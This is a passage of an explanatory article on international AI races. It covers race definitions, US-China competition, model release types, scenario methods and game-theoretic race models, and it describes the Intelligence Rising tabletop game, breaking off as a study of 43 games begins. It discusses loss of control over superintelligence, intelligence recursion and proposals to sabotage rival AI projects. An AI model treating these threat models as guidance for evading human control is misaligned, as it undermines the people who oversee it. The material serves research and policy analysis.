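# Scenarios of International AI Races and the Effects of Frontier Model Releases

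## AI races, model releases and scenario methods

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states hurry to build more capable AI because each fears the consequences of another getting there first. The race that gets the most attention is between the United States and China. The competitors are mainly companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the American side and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and many others on the Chinese side. They compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would be much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

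No international AI race has yet reached its end, so analysts have borrowed tools from military and business planning to study how one might unfold. The main tool is the scenario, a detailed account of one possible future. Meanwhile, AI companies release new models every few months, and each release has publicly observable effects on prices, policy and rivals' plans.

### What makes a competition a race

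A race differs from ordinary competition between firms in that participants feel compelled to hurry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes nations and corporations as feeling they "must rapidly build and deploy AIs to secure their positions". In their hurry, they give up something, usually testing and safeguards, that each might have kept if it could have trusted the others to do the same.

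Fear that a rival is racing can be enough to start an AI race, even when the rival is not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Yet in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. If they are right about China, the commission was proposing to race in response to an American estimate of Chinese intentions rather than an actual Chinese race to superintelligence.

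Companies race for commercial gain. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, but its government can slow all domestic competitors at once. States have no higher authority that can do this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states guard their relative power out of necessity rather than a wish to dominate, because threats can come unexpectedly and help may not come at all.

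Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. An American programme meant as a precaution looks like a threat to China, and the Chinese response then seems to confirm the American worry. But self-interest does not necessarily require a state to race. A government that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control gains nothing by building it first, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

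Races between companies and races between states also overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of repeated plays of an AI development game, describes races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. States backed companies in most games, through funding, procurement or partnerships. States competed directly in a large minority of games, which often required nationalisation because the companies were ahead in research. These frequencies only describe how players behaved in the game. Still, current American policy looks much like the state-backed form. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", aimed to remove regulation that hinders private developers.

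*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's narrower 1979 definition of a conventional arms race, in which two or more nations simultaneously raise military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. Military AI did not come close to meeting this test. Bloomberg Government estimated AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of the American defence budget. That estimate is old, but even with a newer one, a test based on defence budgets could miss an intense AI race, because private firms do most of the investing and most of what they build is not weaponry.

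Assessments of AI capability are also imprecise and often wrong, whereas each side in the Cold War could at least try to count the other's missiles. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two states could interpret the same evidence differently and go to war, each expecting to win.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing that ended the space race. They add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to make competitors faster too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an opposing view, the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research, after which even a small lead would compound and become impossible for competitors to close.

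The dispute is largely about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Arbel and Tokson accept that such a loop could produce a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to weaken it. They see a six-month lead as a modest commercial advantage, whereas on the dominance view it might be decisive.

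### From training to internal use to release

A developer trains a model on very large amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Staff start using the model before this training ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development. It also cites OpenAI's account of researchers using Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

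Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including a model that outsiders cannot use. Much of the literature counts only models that stay inside the company. Charnock and colleagues define internal use by the task, and count any model whose work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Their definition is more useful for studying races, since a released model can speed up its developer's research just as a secret one can. Staff may also use a version that is more capable or has fewer safety filters than the one customers get.

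The head start that developers get from using models internally before release has varied. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The only known figure for GPT-5 is three weeks of outside testing, which sets a minimum for its head start. Delaney and colleagues think the period has shortened, though companies often do not disclose it.

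The delay before a model's public release could lengthen again, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may keep a model internal for its whole lifetime. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One interviewee foresaw companies training a large model, withholding it, and selling cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs to copy some of its abilities). Twenty opinions are thin evidence, but the incentive to withhold models is real enough. California and New York now require frontier developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, so regulators may learn something about models that rivals never see.

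Release begins when people outside the developer get access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. For the purposes of a race, three kinds of release matter:

- In a general release anyone can use the model, through an app or through an interface that lets other software send it requests, while the model itself stays on servers the developer controls.
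- In a limited release only chosen users get access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in this way.
- In an open-weight release the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, and anyone can download and run it. The training code and data usually stay private.

A developer can cut off a customer under a general or limited release. It cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

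### How a release can change a race

Revenue is the plainest route. Customers' payments, and the investment that a strong model attracts, buy chips and staff for the next one.

A release also shows rivals what is possible. Arbel and Tokson's example is o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the model's success where to direct their efforts, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

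Besides learning from a released model, rivals can distil it by training their own model on its outputs, or build directly on published weights. DeepSeek did the latter when it made smaller versions of R1 from Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

A rival's researchers can also use the released model as a research tool. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research.

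The last route is government alarm. Officials who see a foreign model do well may respond with funding, restrictions or deregulation. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes American AI policy as at a crossroads after Chinese advances.

The kind of release determines which of these routes are open. Publishing weights gives rivals the most to copy and makes it harder to charge for access, since others can run the model too. A limited release prevents most copying and most use by rivals' researchers, but it can still inform competitors and alarm governments. Even internal use can have those two effects if outsiders learn of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal work, it might push competitors to accelerate their own internal work.

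### Methods for studying a race in advance

Scenario planning began with a similar shortage of evidence. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might start and unfold. Planners at the oil company Shell brought the method into business around 1970, comparing several contrasting futures. The method is much better suited to testing whether a plan would work across futures that differ in important ways than to predicting which of them will happen.

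The European think tank CFG has described in unusual detail how it built its scenario set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. The team listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question. For example, can AI agents speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold? Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one? Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, signed a binding agreement restricting the most advanced models? The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

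Deciding which combinations to discard requires judgement. CFG dropped every combination in which the United States and China escalate their rivalry without AI having automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains automation brings. This political assumption is debatable, and a reader who sees only the finished scenarios would not know that CFG had made it.

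In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments or companies in a future scenario and decide how to act as a facilitator introduces events. The exercise can show how people with given aims and partial information might react to one another, and it often reveals moves that a lone planner would have missed. Researchers cannot use it to estimate how often those moves would happen in reality, because the outcome depends on who plays and what the facilitator allows.

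A written forecast follows one timeline, usually with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", written in 2021, is an early example for AI. Such a forecast sets out what would have to happen, and in what order, to reach a given future. This exposes gaps that a vaguer account would hide, and readers can later check the forecast against events. Its weakness is that each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole story, even though the added detail may make it feel more convincing. A story that needs ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance, has about a 35 percent chance of happening.

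Mathematical models reduce an AI race to a few factors, such as the value of winning, the danger of haste and what each side knows about the other. The modeller specifies these factors and works out what rational competitors would do. A model can show, for example, whether having more competitors leads to more or less risk-taking if its assumptions hold. Testing those assumptions requires other kinds of evidence.

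People often confuse scenarios, forecasts and recommendations, partly because the same authors tend to write all three. A scenario describes something that could happen. A forecast is an estimate of how likely it is or when it will happen, and events can prove it wrong. A recommendation is advice about what someone should do, and it depends on a view of what is worth protecting as well as a view of the future. CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive". It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, and the reason it gave was that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that the benign outcome was unlikely. The number of CFG scenarios that include misuse therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of misuse.

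### The United States and China in late 2026

Most accounts put American developers slightly ahead. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead in leading models, with access to advanced chips as its one undeniable advantage. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap might be nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures can all be roughly right, since a few points on a test may take months of work to gain. An American researcher interviewed in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the gap "narrow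 and fragile". *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts competitors instead, comparing three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. These comparisons rest largely on models that outsiders can test, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be larger or smaller than any of these estimates.

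## Mathematical models of a race and the value of a lead

Mathematical models of an AI race describe how careful a rational competitor would be when being careful slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice that later models still build on. It also puts a value on a lead by showing how much caution a given lead allows.

### Trading safety for speed

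Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of a working, profitable AI and a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe.

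Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels if a rival wins safely. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D, because that is roughly its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore gains from cutting safety whenever

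s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is s = min(1, D/e). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The leader always wins in this version of the model, and it takes risks only because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it.

The model measures lead and safety on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 means that the runner-up could draw level by giving up a fifth of full precautions. With enmity e = 0.5, that lead gives safety s = 0.4, or a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the rival then releases a better model that halves the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2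 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With the original lead of 0.2, halving e to 0.25 doubles safety to 0.8, as doubling the lead would. Nobody knows how to express the American lead over China on this scale, so the example shows only the direction of the effects.

Advocates of racing often rely on this mechanism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would follow human aims. The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it knows exactly how likely a disaster is, a reason that a government doubting the danger would not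 have.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which teams know everyone's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners, and in all three cases a higher µ makes disaster less likely. As µ approaches zero, teams take no precautions.

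They found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when teams know least. For bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge, though this order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low. Knowing no team's capability, including one's own, remains the safest of the three cases.

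More teams make disaster more likely when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger if µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought persuading groups to merge was the most useful way to change the number of competitors.

A model release gives rivals the kind of information that this result warns about, since they can test the model and see how far behind they are. But secrecy is not necessarily safer overall. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race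 could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it drives companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps is mainly concerned with war, and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents, so publishing test results might make war less likely but accidents more likely.

### Three games with different advice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose how carefully to race. In later models, states decide whether to race at all, and their decisions depend on how each state ranks four possible outcomes. The table shows the ranking for one of two states, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

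| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to work at RAND in the 1950s. In this game, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Promises of restraint have little effect unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking them.

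In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does. A state in this position would race if its rival held back but would give way if the rival was certain to race, so each has a reason to look committed first. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, losing to the rival is worse than a mutual race. A government that expects a mutual race to end in war or loss of control is therefore playing chicken, unless it fears foreign domination more, in which case it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

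In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable outcomes, and the states need enough confidence in each other to reach mutual restraint.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing describes a trust dilemma. They accept its premises for the sake of argument: the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, governments know this, and each cares most about its own survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

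The first risk is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but that would contradict the premises. The United States could try to hide the project, but its data centres are too large to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and an American victory uncertain.

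The next danger is loss of control. Only an abrupt jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, because a slow improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene, but developers would also find an AI system hardest to control during an abrupt jump. The last danger is a domestic coup. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of a superintelligence could stage one because it would have the same overwhelming advantage over its fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

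Rendall and colleagues make a similar case, which they call a "triple risk". They share the first two dangers, but their other one is being overtaken, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States. They are less sure about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of runaway AI progress might alarm a government as much.

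Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might race even if it took the danger to humanity seriously. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the choice.

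Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (These follow their written definition. Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above one in nine. This is why they think such an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

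That low threshold depends on the assumption that holding back alone is hardly worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone scores −10 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 58 percent. People who argue for racing tend to think being left behind would be that bad.

Verification is disputed too. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because satellites can see its huge data centres. They admit that it would be harder to detect if training were spread across many sites or became much more efficient. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so intertwined that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. That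 exception looks weaker now that the companies aiming for superintelligence sell their frontier models to ordinary customers, because a data centre's purpose is much harder to establish from outside than its existence.

### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest favoured a pause. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can exceed anything they could gain by winning. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

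P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Racing against a rival that pauses also improves a state's odds of winning. The improvement is smaller when there is more uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between two level states, with the lowest uncertainty the paper plots, its formulas imply that when C is below about 1.6, each state will race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

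A lead changes this. Suppose C is 2, so the states could have agreed to pause while they were level, and one then gains a lead of 0.2. The leader now pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The paper calls this "subversion". In *Racing to the Precipice* a longer lead always increases safety, but here it can remove the basis for an agreement, because the laggard is no longer willing to pause.

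The "moratorium" in the model amounts to slow and fully careful development rather than a ban, because one state still wins when both pause. The model also keeps the danger of racing at 15 percent however close the competition is, so it leaves out the downward pressure on safety that Armstrong and colleagues set out to study.

The paper also argues that governments' estimate of C is rising. Its evidence includes American opinion polls, statements by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that public concern has grown, but most of it predates the deregulatory American policy of 2025, and none of it measures how Chinese leaders weigh the danger.

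Other models include factors that these simple games omit. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for the returns that states earn before anyone reaches AGI and the states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

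### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that when a state sees a rival approaching superintelligence, it should threaten to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. A rival that believes the threat has less reason to try. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how this would work. States already routinely spy on one another's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. Frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. States would agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses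 and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections could replace some spying and sabotage. Mutual threats to computing centres also appear in *AI 2040*, a scenario covered later.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state loses its programme whether it gives in or is successfully sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less alarming research methods. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, that threats of sabotage can delay and redirect a project they cannot prevent.

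Other critics doubt that a state could act in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal requires. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too short a time for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous. The second reply is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a strategy that depends on striking at the right moment needs good information about rivals more than most alternatives do.

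*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation is reliable and its source is usually obvious, whereas a cyberattack may fail or leave the victim unsure whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and doesn't need retaliation or a known culprit. An anonymous attack can still start a war if the victim blames the wrong party.

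Keeping projects vulnerable also conflicts with protecting them. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack, because attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail. Under MAIM, the same measures would look threatening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could withstand a rival's breakthrough without having to prevent it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

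### Does the first mover win?

All these arguments depend on how much the winner gains. If the winner gains less, enmity is lower in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and W is lower in the moratorium model. In the example of two level states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the catastrophe cost at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to about 0.8.

A state would have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons to gain a decisive military advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even AGI could not do this reliably. An attacker would need to destroy almost every weapon at once, or build a nearly perfect defence, and could never rehearse either under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Hendrycks and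 Khoja reply that a state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new inventions faster than its rivals could counter them, so its advantage would not rest on a single weapon.

Fearon's argument is stronger as long as a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, because the attacker would have to succeed almost completely. But his argument relies on what is known about weapons today, and a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of. Mueller also points out that a government might attack if it believed, even wrongly, that its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it.

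A country could gain economic dominance without having to defeat a nuclear deterrent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether an early lead in AGI could bring such dominance, or whether rivals would catch up by investing and imitating. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* predicts a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI. No lead has yet lasted long enough to shut out competitors, though that is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did most AI research.

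*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists as one of its limitations that the race might continue after one state wins, since the runner-up could still build its own superintelligence. The leader's precautions would then not protect anyone from the runner-up's mistakes.

### Other assumptions in the models

The formula s = min(1, D/e) requires both sides to know the lead, but estimates of the American lead over China differ. The paper that presents the moratorium model conjectures that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, which is in line with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safer. That finding covers teams that know they are ignorant. A government that is confidently wrong may behave differently, for example by racing against a lead that does not exist.

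The models also give the winner a fixed prize. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the value of AI to a country depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. If careless development damages the prize, a hurried victory is worth less than the models assume, and the leader has another reason to slow down. Real accidents also vary in severity, but Armstrong and colleagues allow only complete success or disaster, so their teams never suffer a small failure that persuades everyone to be more careful.

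Finally, most of the models that compare states treat each one as a single decision-maker. An American administration faces elections every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. Companies have their own interests, and Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, including by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A state focused only on winning would be unlikely to allow such sales. These conflicts of interest can affect the outcome in tabletop games such as Intelligence Rising.

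## Intelligence Rising: a tabletop game of states and AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which people play governments and companies competing to build very advanced AI. Unlike most of the mathematical models, it treats a government and its companies as separate teams whose goals may differ.

Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, began developing the game in 2017 as a role-play with almost no rules. James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher joined him, and they and several colleagues gave it a structure at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, lists the game's first purpose as making "radically transformative AI" and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students. The term means AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The game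 is mainly a teaching tool, but the people who run it have also used it as evidence of how a race might go.

### The rules

Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the United States, China, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power, budget and AI talent, a single score that covers researchers, data and computing power.

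A round represents two years and takes about half an hour. Games last four to six rounds, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' introductory slides for players. In each round the teams negotiate, and then every team makes two kinds of decision:

- It chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a new law to a cyberattack. At least one must be public.
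- It divides all its AI talent among research projects and products, in public or in secret.

No team knows what the others have chosen until everyone has committed. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, privately tells each team the results of its secret moves, and describes what has happened to the world.

Dice decide most moves whose outcome is uncertain, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, one unit gives the team a 33 percent chance and four units give it an 80 percent chance.

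Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the last of the tree's four levels, basic research makes possible AGI, which the game defines as an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of narrower systems that could together do much the same work.

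A team wins by developing either of these safely, or by keeping one of its scores for power or budget three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability (a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10) falls to 0, or if any team builds fourth-level AI without sufficient safety measures. A final dice roll decides whether the measures were sufficient. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but the facilitator usually calls for a roll even when the teams have agreed to go slowly and kept to the agreement.

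### An example turn

The moves below are mostly ones that players have made in real games. The amounts of talent and the dice results are invented.

| Team | First policy action (public) | Second policy action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Secretly builds up cyber power | 1 talent on safety |
| China | Invests in chip factories | Secretly hacks Alphabet to watch its research | 1 talent on safety |
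| Alphabet | Opens research centres in Europe and Africa | Publicly spends budget on hiring | 4 talent on a general language model, in public |
| Tencent | Funds university scholarships | Secretly lends its cyber power to China's operation | 3 talent on the same model, in secret |

Alphabet rolls 2, 3, 5 and 6, so it has its language model. Tencent rolls 1, 3 and 4 and fails. China's hack succeeds, and the facilitator tells only the Chinese players what they have learned.

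Alphabet publishes its result and gains one talent, because good researchers want to work where the breakthroughs happen. The language model also unlocks two more cards: Prompt Continuation, a product worth one point of budget to the team that develops it, and Automated Propaganda, a capability worth one point of soft power. Since Alphabet worked in public, Tencent can build on the model too, so its failed roll has set it back only slightly.

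In the next round Alphabet develops the product and another team develops the propaganda tool. The facilitator announces that disinformation is spreading. If the American team responds, it uses one of its two policy actions and has only one left for chips, China or the coming election.

### What a release does in the game

Products, papers and capabilities all make the developer stronger for the next round, much as revenue from a real release pays for the next model. Many applications also come with "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment. If nobody deals with a concern, global stability falls, which hurts everyone. By the fourth round, stability has typically dropped to 2 or 3. A company can therefore benefit from each release while the governments use up their actions dealing with the consequences.

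Publishing matters most near the end. When one team publishes the basic research needed for the fourth level, or the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery, other teams can put their talent into building the final system. More than one team often succeeds on the last turn. Each makes its own safety roll, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If three teams each had a 70 percent chance of a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be 34 percent. *Racing to the Precipice* omits this danger because its race ends when the first team finishes.

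Secrecy prevents rivals from catching up in this way, but a secret project is a target for theft. A team that hides its safety research because it might reveal something about the team's capabilities also leaves other teams less prepared to make their own systems safe.

The game is less useful for studying the kinds of release that have mattered most since DeepSeek's R1. Its designers concede that they had difficulty representing start-ups and companies that publish their models' weights. A start-up can appear as an outside shock, but it has no team and no continuing part in the story. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes newer games in which players can represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, so these games at least include more of the real competitors.

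### The study of 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated the games, sometimes together, and wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who facilitated none of them. The core rules hardly changed over the period. The study leaves out games that used a "policy tree", a chart of possible AI policies that the team added in 2023.

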